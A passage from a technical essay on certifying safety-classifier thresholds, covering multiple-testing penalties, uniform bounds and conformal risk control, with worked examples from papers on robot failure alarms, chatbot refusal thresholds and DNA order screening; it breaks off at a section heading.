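A more recent application is closer to the safety problem because it limits missed detections while minimizing false alarms. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization*, Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein (2026) use a microphone array to locate up to three people speaking in a room. One threshold determines when the system stops declaring more speakers, and three more determine the size of the region it draws around each speaker. With 15 values per threshold, there are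 50,625 possible combinations.

The two limits, each with δ = 10%, allow on average at most 0.1 undetected speakers per recording and at most 0.1 detected speakers outside their region. From the certified settings, the researchers choose the one with the fewest false alarms. Because a recording can contain several errors, the losses can exceed 1, so the researchers use a different p-value that allows for this.

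They calibrated on 1,200 simulated recordings, tested on 300 and repeated this for 100 random partitions. Each of the two rates exceeded its limit in fewer than 10% of the trials. The rates were mostly well below the limits, so the method was more conservative than necessary. Violations were even rarer with 600 or 900 calibration recordings, because a smaller sample makes the tests stricter.

The researchers also calibrated thresholds on simulated recordings and tested them on real ones. This breaks the sampling assumption, so the statistical guarantee no longer applied, though they tried to compensate by aligning the peak heights in the two kinds of data. Both rates again stayed well within their limits, but for stationary speakers the test set had only 20 recordings, ten of them with two speakers. An operator who calibrates a safety classifier on synthetic attacks faces much the same problem,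 and real attackers also have a reason to differ from the simulated ones.

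## How much the correction for testing many thresholds costs

A valid search over many thresholds usually either makes each test stricter or sets some of the data aside. As a result, the operator needs more harmful examples or gets more false alarms. This increase is the multiple-testing penalty. It is zero for a single score whose thresholds are tested in order, but in the running example the most cautious method more than doubles the false-alarm rate.

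### The smallest sample that can pass

Suppose a procedure shares δ equally among m tests. A threshold with no misses among n harmful examples has a p-value of (1 − α)ⁿ, so it passes if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ/m. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ [ln(1/δ) + ln m] / [−ln(1 − α)].

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the first term is 298.1, so a single test needs 299 examples. Splitting δ between two tests adds 69 examples, splitting it among 100 adds 458, and splitting it among 1,000 adds 687.

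| Tests sharing δ = 5% | Minimum harmful examples, α = 5% | Minimum harmful examples, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or a fixed sequence of any length | 59 | 299 |
| 2 | 72 | 368 |
| 20 | 117 | 597 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 | 1,673 |

The minimum number of harmful examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For α = 1%, each further example without a miss multiplies the p-value by 0.99, so 229 more examples make it ten times smaller, which is enough to correct for ten times as many tests. Testing ten trillion settings would require only 3,279 harmful examples.

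A sample of the minimum size rarely yields a useful threshold, so false alarms are a better measure of the penalty.

### The penalty in false alarms

The table below compares the methods on the running example, with 1,000 harmful examples and α = δ = 5%. The false-alarm rate is the median over calibration sets, assuming a fine grid of thresholds. The last column shows roughly how many harmful examples each method would need to match the 10.9% false-alarm rate that fixed sequence testing achieves with 1,000.

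| Method | Level of each test | Misses allowed | False-alarm rate | Examples needed for 10.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 5% | 38 in 1,000 | 10.9% | 1,000 |
| Two walks, δ/2 each | 2.5% | 36 in 1,000 | 11.3% | 1,400 |
| Fixed sequence on half of the data | 5% | 16 in 500 | 12.2% | 2,000 |
| Twenty starting points | 0.25% | 31 in 1,000 | 12.7% | 2,800 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 0.05% | 28 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 3,800 |
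| Bonferroni, 1,000 thresholds | 0.005% | 24 in 1,000 | 15.1% | 5,300 |
| Band valid at every threshold | – | 11 in 1,000 | 23.2% | 11,600 |

On a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 thresholds causes about 42,000 more false alarms than fixed sequence testing. Its lower threshold typically misses 25 harmful requests instead of 39, so there are about 3,000 extra false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, even though the operator had already decided that a miss rate of 5% was acceptable.

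Testing on half of the data, as Pareto testing does, is nearly as restrictive here as using twenty starting points. The two are equally restrictive when the sample is so small that no misses are allowed. A test on half of the data then requires (1 − α)^(n/2) ≤ δ, which is the same as (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ². For δ = 5%, δ² is 0.25%, which equals δ/20.

Halving the data does less harm when the sample is large. The observed miss rate has to lie below the limit α by a margin of about z × √(α(1 − α)/n), where z is 1.64 for a test at 5%. Halving n multiplies the margin by √2, which is about the same as keeping all the data and raising z to 2.33, the value for a test at 1%. Halving a large sample therefore widens the margin about as much as splitting the 5% among five starting points. Setting half the data aside is reasonable for an operator with plenty of it, but harder to justify with only 150 harmful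 examples.

### Why Bonferroni overcharges for neighbouring thresholds

The Bonferroni correction adds up the chances that each bad threshold wrongly passes. The sum is an upper bound on the chance that at least one of them passes, but it is close to that chance only if wrong passes rarely happen together. When the thresholds are all on one score, wrong passes nearly always happen together, so the bound is loose.

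With 1,000 thresholds evenly spaced between 0 and 3 in the running example, neighbouring thresholds near 1.2 have on average only about 0.25 harmful calibration examples between them. In nearly four cases out of five there are none, so the two thresholds have the same misses and the same p-value. The correction still counts both tests, although the second adds no new chance of error.

We can calculate how much stricter the correction is than necessary, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad threshold passes too. The first bad threshold passes the corrected test only with 24 or fewer misses in 1,000. If its true miss rate is just above 5%, the probability of this is 0.0024%, about one two-thousandth of the 5% risk the operator accepted. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise note that the family-wise error under Bonferroni is typically much smaller than δ.

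*Multiple testing* (2026), an introduction to these methods, notes that Bonferroni has rather poor power when many p-values are strongly and positively dependent. It is close to the best possible method when the p-values are independent and nearly all of the null hypotheses are true. For independent tests, Šidák's correction allows a slightly higher level, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), but the gain is almost nothing. With 100 tests, the level rises from 0.0500% to 0.0513%, which still allows 28 misses in the running example.

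The same problem arises with thresholds that determine whether a language model answers a question or abstains. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this case and warns that the Bonferroni correction can be conservative when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. It offers fixed sequence testing from several starting points as an alternative.

When the candidates include several classifiers, it is better to split δ across the classifiers than across all their thresholds. Suppose there are five classifiers with 200 thresholds each. A flat Bonferroni correction tests each of the 1,000 thresholds at δ/1,000, or 0.005%, which allows 24 misses. Running one fixed sequence of tests for each classifier at δ/5, or 1%, allows 34. For a classifier like the one in the running example, this would lower the typical false-alarm rate from 15.1% to 11.8%.

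A correction can still be worthwhile if the order of testing is doubtful. For this reason, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* corrects for all 59 of its thresholds. In the running example, correcting for 59 thresholds allows 29 misses and gives 13.3% false alarms, 2.4 percentage points more than without the correction. The correction protects against a useless order, although using a few starting points further up the range would add fewer false alarms.

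### Bands that hold at every threshold

The band valid at every threshold, called a uniform band, comes from the one-sided form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which adds

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

to every observed miss rate. For n = 1,000 and δ = 5% this is 3.9 percentage points. A threshold can meet a 5% limit only if its observed miss rate is at most 1.1%, so it may have 11 misses in 1,000. (The two-sided form, which also gives a lower bound, would allow only 7.)

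The band has the same width everywhere, so it has to be wide enough for true miss rates near 50%, where random variation in the observed rate is greatest. The operator is interested in low miss rates, and the band is much wider than necessary for those because the variation is much smaller when the true rate is near 5%.

This is clearest in the minimum sample size. With no misses, the band certifies a limit of α only if n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2α²). Lowering α from 5% to 1% therefore raises the minimum about 25-fold, from 600 harmful examples to 14,979. Fixed sequence testing needs 59 and 299 for the same limits.

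Other bands become narrower as the error rate falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite one by Anthony and Shawe-Taylor that, with probability 1 − δ, keeps the true rate F and the observed rate F̂ within

F − F̂ ≤ √F × √((4/n) × ln(8(n + 1)/δ))

at every threshold. With 100,000 harmful examples and α = 1%, it allows an observed miss rate of 0.74%, compared with 0.61% for the band of constant width and about 0.95% for fixed sequence testing. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, however, it allows only one miss.

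A band bounds the miss rate at every threshold. Unlike with the tests, the operator can therefore choose the miss limit α after seeing the data, or change it later, and the bound still holds. An operator who has already fixed α doesn't need that freedom and should use the tests.

### Comparisons on image data

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared uniform bounds, Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing on a model that lists the objects in photographs from MS COCO, a collection with 80 classes of everyday objects. The model listed every class whose estimated probability reached a threshold, and the limit applied to the average share of wrong labels in its lists. The researchers used 4,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for validation, tested 1,001 thresholds with δ = 10%, and plotted the results of 100 random splits.

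With a limit of 50% wrong labels, the lists had the following lengths. The error limit holds in each case, so longer lists are better because they leave out fewer objects.

| Method | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | 5 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 24 |
| Fixed sequence, several starts | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
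| Fixed sequence, one start | 6 | 9 | 13 | 21 | 26 |

The methods rank as expected, but the differences between them are small, mostly because the sample is large and the limit is loose. With 4,000 photographs, a threshold passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test under Bonferroni if at most about 46.9% of the listed labels are wrong on average, compared with about 48.6% under fixed sequence testing. That difference of less than two points changes the threshold only slightly. The correction is likely to have a larger effect for a safety team with a few hundred harmful examples and a strict limit.

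The same paper includes two more comparisons on real data. One limits an image classifier's error rate to 15% among the photographs for which it gives an answer, using 5,000 ImageNet images for calibration. The other predicts household medical spending, using 3,946 households for calibration. The researchers say the uniform bound performed quite poorly in all three applications, even though they had carefully optimized it. For the limit on wrong labels, they found it heavily conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples.

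The methods differed most in their simulation with a V-shaped error rate. At an error limit of 0.2, Bonferroni and fixed sequence testing did equally well, while the uniform bound certified no settings. Bonferroni may have matched fixed sequence testing because the simulated settings were much less alike than thresholds on one score. The underlying noise had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring settings and 0.12 between settings twenty steps apart.

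### Forty starting points for a robot alarm

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* shows the drawback a correction can have when samples are small. The researchers limit the false-alarm rate of a robot's failure alarm on successful attempts and require the alarm to warn early of a minimum share of failures.

They test 181 thresholds by fixed sequence testing from 40 starting points. With δ = 10%, each walk runs at 0.25%. The calibration sets in the main experiment contained only 66 to 90 successful attempts and 92 to 120 failures. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the exact binomial test then allows the following numbers of false alarms:

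| Design | Level of each test | Allowed in 66 successes | Allowed in 90 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Two walks | 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Forty starting points | 0.25% | 0 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, 181 thresholds | 0.055% | cannot pass | 0 |

The researchers ran the procedure on 14 divisions of the data. For each false-alarm limit, they looked for the highest early-warning target that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs. At a limit of 10%, it certified no target in any run. At 15%, it certified a target in 7 of the 14 runs, but that target was early warning for only 15% of failures. At limits from 20% to 50%, it certified a target in 7 to 10 runs.

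With the limit on false alarms set at 15%, the certified alarms raised false alarms on 5.3% of new successful attempts at familiar tasks and gave early warning of 39.2% of failures. Some of the gap between 5.3% and 15% is unavoidable with so few attempts, but the forty starting points probably cause much of it.

They also seem unnecessary. The alarm gives early warning exactly when the highest score before the failure reaches the threshold, so raising the threshold can never add early warnings or false alarms. The two-walk method therefore applies, and it runs each test at 5% instead of 0.25%. It might well have certified some runs at the 10% limit.

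On a real robot, the researchers had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration, so no choice of method would have helped much. Even a single test at δ = 10% needs 22 successful attempts with no false alarms to certify a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate.

### A correction over every method, threshold and sample size

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 92.9% of the time. A rule accepts the classifier's answer if a doubt score is low enough, and the aim is to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%.

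The study compares five scores, each with 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, which makes 315 rules. Gogulapati applies a Bonferroni correction to all of them together, so with δ = 5% each rule is tested at about 0.016%. Three of the scores use only the classifier's own probabilities and perform almost identically. One of them is entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Another score measures how far an image lies from typical examples of its predicted class. The certified rules accepted these shares of 10,000 test images:

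| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 calibration images | 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| Probabilities and distance combined | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

The entropy rule chosen with 1,000 images accepted 846 of them, 15 of which were wrong, for an observed error rate of 1.8%. If the rule had been fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.7%. Correcting for the number of thresholds tested raises the bound to 4.0%, so the correction adds more than ordinary sampling error does. The bound is still below the 5% target because the next threshold on the grid accepts too many errors.

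Suppose the next threshold accepts 900 of the 1,000 images. At that share, 3.1% of the accepted test images were errors, so we would expect about 28 errors in 900. The threshold would pass a single test, which allows more than 30 errors, but fail with the correction for 315 rules, which allows only 22. The correction therefore lowers the share of images accepted by roughly five percentage points with 1,000 calibration images, and by more with 250.

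With the correction, a rule tested on 250 images must accept at least 171 of them to pass, even if it makes no errors. A single test fixed at half of the images would allow two errors in 125. The distance score has an error rate of about 1% at that point, so it would usually pass. It fails to certify anything with 250 images because of both the correction and the weakness of the score.

Gogulapati wanted every comparison in the study to rest on one guarantee, which is reasonable for a research paper. An operator who has already chosen one score and has one calibration set needs to correct for only 21 rules, which allows about 27 errors in 900 instead of 22. Gogulapati also notes that a smaller family of rules or a sequential procedure could raise the share of accepted images, but did not test either. The study's second target, an error rate of 10%, needed no further correction because it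 uses the same 315 upper bounds. If those bounds all hold, they can be compared with any number of targets.

### Which cost dominates

The false-alarm rate of a certified threshold has three parts. The first comes from the classifier's trade-off curve and would remain with unlimited data. The second is the margin for ordinary sampling error, which even a single test requires. Only the third is the multiple-testing penalty. In the running example with α = δ = 5%, the curve alone gives 8.8% false alarms, and the typical totals are:

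| Harmful examples | Fixed sequence | Half of the data | Twenty starts | Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | Bonferroni, 1,000 thresholds | Uniform band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13.5% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 22.7% | 26.4% | none certified |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 12.2% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

With 300 examples, a Bonferroni correction over 1,000 thresholds adds 12.9 points to a sampling error of 4.7 points. At that sample size, only a better classifier or more data would matter more than the choice of testing procedure. With 10,000 examples, the same correction adds less than one point, and most of the false alarms come from the classifier's tradeoff between misses and false alarms, whatever the testing procedure.

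The correction and the sampling error shrink at the same rate as data grows, so the correction never becomes negligible by comparison. In large samples, a single test needs a margin of 1.64 standard deviations of the observed miss rate. Correcting for 100 thresholds doubles this to 3.29, and correcting for 1,000 raises it to 3.89. When the margin doubles, an operator needs about four times as much data to get back to the original threshold.

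The correction raises the false alarm rate more when the limit on misses is stricter. At α = 1% with 1,000 harmful examples, Bonferroni over 100 thresholds allows one miss and typically gives a false alarm rate of 47%, compared with 34% for fixed sequence testing. Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds allows no misses and typically gives a rate of 58%.

One can also express these effects as a loss of classifier quality. In the running example with 1,000 examples and α = 5%, sampling error has the same effect on false alarms as moving the two mean scores 0.12 closer together. Using Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds is equivalent to moving them a further 0.20 closer, and using the uniform band instead is equivalent to a further 0.50. A team could lose the benefit of months of work on its classifier by choosing the wrong correction.

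When misses and false alarms are both limited, correcting for many thresholds reduces the chance of certifying any threshold. For α = 5%, β = 15% and 1,000 examples of each kind, the joint test with a Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds would succeed in roughly one calibration set in eight. With 1,000 thresholds, it would succeed in about one in fifty. The two-walk method succeeds in 78% of sets.

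## Bounding the error rates on average instead of with high probability

An operator can drop most of the margin for sampling error by accepting a guarantee weaker than the high-probability one. It limits only the mean of the true miss rate over all possible calibration sets, so low rates from some sets can offset high rates from others. Conformal risk control is a standard way to obtain this weaker guarantee.

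### Conformal risk control for misses

With n harmful calibration examples, the operator deploys the highest threshold whose number of misses, k, satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule treats the next harmful input as if it were already a miss. In the running example, it allows 49 misses in 1,000, so the threshold is the 50th-lowest harmful score. The high-probability rule allows 38 misses.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration examples and the next input is equally likely. (Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.) If no two scores are equal, the next harmful input's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the harmful scores. The classifier misses the input when its score is below the (k + 1)th-lowest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank is k + 1 or lower. The probability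 of a miss is therefore (k + 1)/(n + 1), or 50/1,001 in the example.

This table applies the rule to the running example with α = 5%. The false-alarm rates are medians over calibration sets. For one calibration set in 20, the chosen threshold's miss rate is higher than the value in the last column.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate, high-probability rule | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Miss rate exceeded in 1 set out of 20 |
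|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 9.6% | 23.2% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 4 | 9.3% | 19.2% | 44% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 14 | 9.0% | 13.5% | 46% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 8.8% | 10.9% | 48% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 8.8% | 9.4% | 49% | 5.4% |

With 1,000 examples, the average rule produces about 21,000 fewer false alarms per million requests than the high-probability rule, and its false-alarm rate is almost the one the operator would get with unlimited data. The reduction is much larger with 59 examples. The average rule also has a smaller minimum sample, since k = 0 requires only n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is 19 examples for a 5% limit instead of 59. But the chosen threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5% in nearly half of all calibration sets, and the excess can be large when the sample is small.

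For a single threshold, the two guarantees differ only in how many misses they allow, and anyone who knows n and k can convert one into the other. For example, a threshold with 38 misses has an average miss rate of 39/1,001, or 3.9%, and a threshold with 49 misses has a p-value of 48%.

### When an average is enough

Suppose a provider calibrates a separate threshold for each of 50 customers, using 1,000 fresh harmful examples per customer, and every customer has the same amount of harmful traffic. The overall miss rate would fall between about 4.8% and 5.2% in 95 cases out of 100. An average guarantee is therefore enough for a provider that cares about total misses. But each customer has only one threshold, and about half of the customers would have a miss rate above 5%. Their miss rates wouldn't average out over time, because the same threshold applies to every later input.

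An operator with one classifier and one calibration set is in the customer's position, and so is a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system meets a limit.

Both kinds of guarantee also average over inputs, which can hide a high error rate in a dangerous group. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that analyzes video of gallbladder operations to confirm that the surgeon has exposed the right anatomy before placing the first clip. Three experts rated each video, and in disputed videos two judged the exposure insufficient and one judged it sufficient. A threshold calibrated to an average false-confirmation rate of 10% wrongly confirmed 8 of 39 disputed test videos, or 21%. A threshold chosen with Learn-then-Test, using several limits including one for disputed videos, wrongly confirmed only 2 of the 39, but the share of sufficient videos confirmed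 on time fell from 35% to 10%.

Xiang and colleagues' rule both replaced the average guarantee and protected specific groups. The separate limit for disputed videos probably matters more here, because a high-probability limit on all videos together would still have let errors concentrate in the disputed ones.

### Losses that move both ways

Conformal risk control also works for losses other than misses. If B is the largest possible loss, the operator chooses the least cautious threshold at which (sum of calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The guarantee requires that each example's loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

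*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the proof into two steps. The first step considers a threshold chosen from all n + 1 examples, including the new one, so that their average loss is at most α. All the examples play the same role in this choice, so the new example's expected loss is also at most α. The operator can't compute this threshold, so the second step compares it with the one the operator does compute. That one assumes the worst possible loss for the new example, so it is at least as cautious. If more caution never raises a loss, the new example's loss is no higher than at the first threshold, and its expected loss is still at most α.

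The last step fails for a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. In the running example, if half the inputs are harmful and half are harmless, and every error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss falls from 50% at the lowest threshold to 6.7% at 1.5, then climbs back towards 50%. Lowering the threshold can prevent misses but can also cause false alarms, so neither direction is more cautious for every example, and neither end of the range is a safe fallback.

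The failure can be severe when there are many settings to search. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a known counterexample in which every setting but the last has a true loss of p, above the limit, and the last has none. The errors at different settings are independent. If q is the chance that one bad setting looks acceptable, the average loss after searching m bad settings is

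p × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ].

Suppose there are 100 calibration examples, the limit α on the average loss is 5%, and each bad setting has a true error rate p of 10%. A bad setting passes if it makes at most 4 errors on the calibration examples, which happens with probability q = 2.4%. Searching 20 bad settings gives an average loss of 3.8%, which is within the limit, but searching 100 gives 9.1%, which exceeds it.

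### A multiple-testing penalty in the average

Aldirawi and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. For m settings and losses between 0 and 1, the average loss of the chosen setting is at most α + D, where

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The last setting, which the rule uses if no other fits, must have a true loss of at most α. For large m, the excess D grows like √(log m / n).

The logarithm of m comes from adding probabilities over the m settings, as in the Bonferroni correction. The chosen setting's observed loss is at most α, so its true loss can exceed α by at most the gap between the true and observed losses. Since the operator might choose any setting, the proof bounds the largest gap among all m. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap at one setting is x or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nx²), and adding these probabilities over the settings multiplies the bound by m.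 The first term of D is the value of x at which this sum equals 1, and the second accounts for larger gaps, which are rare. The factor m increases the amount by which the average may exceed its limit, instead of making the tests stricter as it does in a Bonferroni correction.

For 100 settings and 1,000 examples, D is 5.6 percentage points, and doubling the number of settings raises it only to 6.1. The operator can guarantee an average error rate of at most α by aiming for α − D, provided that the last setting meets this stricter target. With 1,000 examples, this is impossible for a 5% limit because D is larger than the limit. With 10,000, the operator has to aim for 3.2%. For yes-or-no errors, Learn-then-Test with a Bonferroni correction over the same 100 settings allows an observed rate of up to about 4.3% and gives a high-probability guarantee. The average bound is stricter here because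 Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the smaller variance of low error rates. Aldirawi and colleagues also develop bounds that use the variance.

They prove that no better rate than √(log m / n) is possible in general for this way of choosing a setting. Their proof uses settings with independent errors and error rates slightly above the limit. Neighbouring thresholds on one score share nearly all their errors, so the actual excess over the limit may be much smaller.

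In a test on object detection, the loss combined missed objects with a penalty for listing too many. The target was 33%, with 200 thresholds and 2,500 calibration images. Over 3,000 random splits, plain conformal risk control had an average loss close to the target and exceeded it in about 48% of splits. This is consistent with its guarantee, because a rule that meets an average target exactly will exceed it about half of the time. The adjusted rule exceeded the target in only about 1% of splits, but its lists averaged 8.7 objects instead of 5.1. Its formal guarantee probably didn't apply, because the loss at the last setting was about 32%, above the rule's adjusted target of about 29%.

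### Stability instead of monotonicity

Angelopoulos replaces the requirement that losses move in one direction with a measure of how much a single example can influence the choice. The argument again starts with a full-data procedure, which sees all n + 1 examples. We then leave out each example in turn, run the operator's procedure on the remaining n, and record the loss on the example left out. The stability gap is the expected amount by which the average of these losses exceeds the average loss of the full-data procedure. If the full-data procedure keeps the expected loss at or below α minus this gap, the operator's procedure keeps it at or below α.

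When the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases, the gap for conformal risk control is zero, which recovers the original guarantee. For other losses, the gap is small if the average loss crosses the limit steeply and stays well away from it elsewhere, because leaving out one example then hardly moves the threshold. The gap is larger if the average loss touches the limit at two distant thresholds, because one example can determine which one is chosen.

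In one experiment, an image classifier could abstain when its confidence was low, and the limit on its error rate among the images it classified was 10%. This error rate can rise or fall as the threshold increases. With 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos estimated a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction, and subtracting the gap from the limit raised it to just above 90%. Learn-then-Test with δ = 10% was much more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee. When the task was to mark tumours in medical images, the estimated gap was 0.007 percentage points with 500 images, so the correction made almost no difference.

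The estimates came from a bootstrap, which resamples the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that the estimated gap is reliable. An operator who uses an estimated gap has a well-supported approximation rather than a finite-sample guarantee. For a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, it may be simpler to return to separate limits, since each error rate only rises or only falls as the threshold increases.

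### Several limits set in order

*MultiRisk* extends average guarantees to systems that run several checks in a fixed order. A chatbot's answer might receive an unsafety score and then an uncertainty score. If the first score exceeds its threshold, the system refuses. If only the second does, it adds a warning. Otherwise it returns the answer unchanged. The aim is to minimize the loss from answers returned unchanged while keeping each intervention's average loss within a set limit.

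The limits therefore apply to the interventions, not to the harm they miss. If each refusal counts as 1, the first budget limits the share of answers refused. The objective accounts for misses if the operator assigns a high penalty to harmful answers.

Raising a threshold makes its own intervention rarer but passes more answers on to later checks. For this reason the algorithm sets the thresholds in turn:

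1. It sets the first threshold by conformal risk control, as low as the first budget permits.
2. It calculates a slightly higher version of that threshold, from a slightly smaller budget.
3. It sets the second threshold as low as the second budget permits, assuming that the first check uses the higher version and so lets more answers through.
4. It continues in this way, with more of these protective versions when there are more checks.

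Without the protective versions, the second threshold would depend on a first threshold that the calibration data had already influenced, and the new input would no longer play the same role as the calibration examples. A simpler algorithm in the paper skips this protection, and in the worst case its average losses can exceed their limits by any amount.

By the theorem, every average loss stays within its budget if the data are exchangeable, the scores are finite, each loss has known bounds, and every example meets the budgets when the thresholds are at their highest. With continuous scores, positive losses and some further conditions, the part of each budget that the algorithm leaves unused shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

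The paper tests the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set for safety training. The aim was to keep answers as helpful as possible under two safety constraints and one uncertainty constraint. Scores came from a language-model judge and a perplexity filter, which measures how unexpected a text is. The averages of the constrained quantities came close to their limits, and both versions of the algorithm reached a lower objective value than the alternatives.

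*MultiRisk* criticizes Learn-then-Test as overly conservative in this problem because of its multiple-testing correction. Part of that conservatism comes from Learn-then-Test's stronger guarantee. The rest depends on which correction is used, and fixed sequence testing might be far less conservative than a Bonferroni correction over every combination of three thresholds.

### Declining to deploy

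An operator who limits both misses and false alarms may want to deploy nothing when no threshold meets both limits. This option does no harm to a high-probability guarantee, but it can make a guarantee on average error rates meaningless.

Suppose the operator in the running example wants to limit misses to 5% and false alarms to 8% on average, though no threshold can meet both limits. The operator takes the 50th-lowest harmful score as the threshold and deploys it only if at most 79 of the 1,000 harmless examples are flagged, the most that the same counting rule allows for an 8% limit. The threshold passes this check in about 26% of calibration sets. In those sets, the true miss rate averages 5.7% and exceeds 5% nearly nine times out of ten.

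The check on false alarms selects calibration sets that lead to high miss rates. A threshold passes the check mainly when it is unusually high, which happens when the harmful examples in the calibration set scored higher than harmful inputs generally do. The sets that lead to lower miss rates were supposed to offset these in the average, but the operator deploys nothing in those cases.

Counting each undeployed classifier as having no misses lowers the overall average miss rate to about 1.5%. The formal guarantee holds only because the average includes these zeros. For deployed classifiers, it implies only that the average miss rate is at most 19% here (α divided by the probability of deployment).

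With the two-walk method from the section on joint limits, at most 5% of all calibration sets produce a deployed threshold that breaks a limit, and declining to deploy can't raise that figure. With the average rule above, about 23% produce a deployed threshold with a miss rate above 5%.

If only misses have a limit, the operator can keep the average guarantee by flagging everything, or sending everything to a reviewer, whenever the preferred threshold is unacceptable. Unlike switching the classifier off, this keeps the lower miss rates in the average. If false alarms also have a limit, flagging everything breaks it.

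### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence encodes something dangerous, usually by comparing it with known hazards. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combines such a comparison with two signals from a protein's text description: a hazard score from a panel of five language models, and the description's similarity to those of known toxins. It then uses conformal risk control to set a threshold that limits the average miss rate to 5%.

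The study used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. In each of ten rounds, Hasan left out one biological family of toxins, such as those from a group of pit vipers, and tested the screener on that family. Each family had 5 to 29 toxins, and the screener missed none of them. It raised no false alarms in nine rounds and flagged 1 of 20 harmless proteins in the other. The sequence comparison alone separated toxins from harmless proteins so poorly that meeting the miss limit required flagging every harmless protein.

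A family that is absent from calibration breaks exchangeability, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to it. Hasan adds an estimate of how far the test scores differ from the calibration scores, which raises the certified ceiling to between 24% and 49%. Even this ceiling is uncertain, because the estimate is rough and could be too low. The perfect results also come from small samples. With no misses among 5 toxins, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is 45%, and with none among 29 it is 9.8%. The instructions to the language models also named a few toxins as examples, which may have revealed some of the families left out.

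Each round had only 51 to 58 toxins for calibration. The exact binomial test needs at least 59 to certify a 5% limit at δ = 5%, so it could not give a high-probability guarantee. The average rule allowed one miss. For a limit of 0.1%, the average rule would need 999 toxins, and Hasan points out that the full database, with about 6,000, is large enough.

### Spending the unused part of the limit

One miss among 51 to 58 toxins corresponds to an average miss rate of 3.4% to 3.8%. A second miss would raise the rate above the 5% limit, so part of the limit goes unused. This often happens with conformal risk control. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to recover some of the unused part.

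Their method uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A valid procedure's average loss is at most the limit, so dividing its loss by the limit gives an e-value. If the average of this e-value is strictly below 1 and the shortfall can be calculated, adding the shortfall gives a larger e-value that is still valid and allows a less cautious choice.

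For conformal risk control, the calculation considers each possible set of n + 1 examples, leaves out each example in turn and works out how much of the total permitted loss is unused. It then redistributes this unused amount among the examples. The resulting threshold is never more cautious than the original and is usually less cautious. An operator can repeat the step, with smaller gains each time.

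Bai and Ramdas tested this on an image classifier that returned a set of possible labels, with 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average set shrank by 17%, from 10.77 to 8.92 labels. Gains of this size require a small calibration set or large steps in the loss. In the running example, the original rule already has an average miss rate of 4.995%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The improved rule also still bounds only the average error rate, and moving that average closer to the limit can only make individual thresholds with error rates above the limit more common.

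## Checking a certificate: common errors and their signs

A reader given a claim such as "misses at most 5%, false alarms at most 10%, confidence 95%" should first ask for the counts. With 1,000 calibration examples of each kind, a single threshold fixed in advance supports this claim only if it produces at most 38 misses and 84 false alarms. The two-walk method allows at most 36 and 81. A report with 49 misses probably relies on a guarantee that holds only on average, which does not justify "confidence 95%". If the counts are low enough, any remaining errors are in how the operator chose the threshold or in the data.

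### Choosing and testing on the same data

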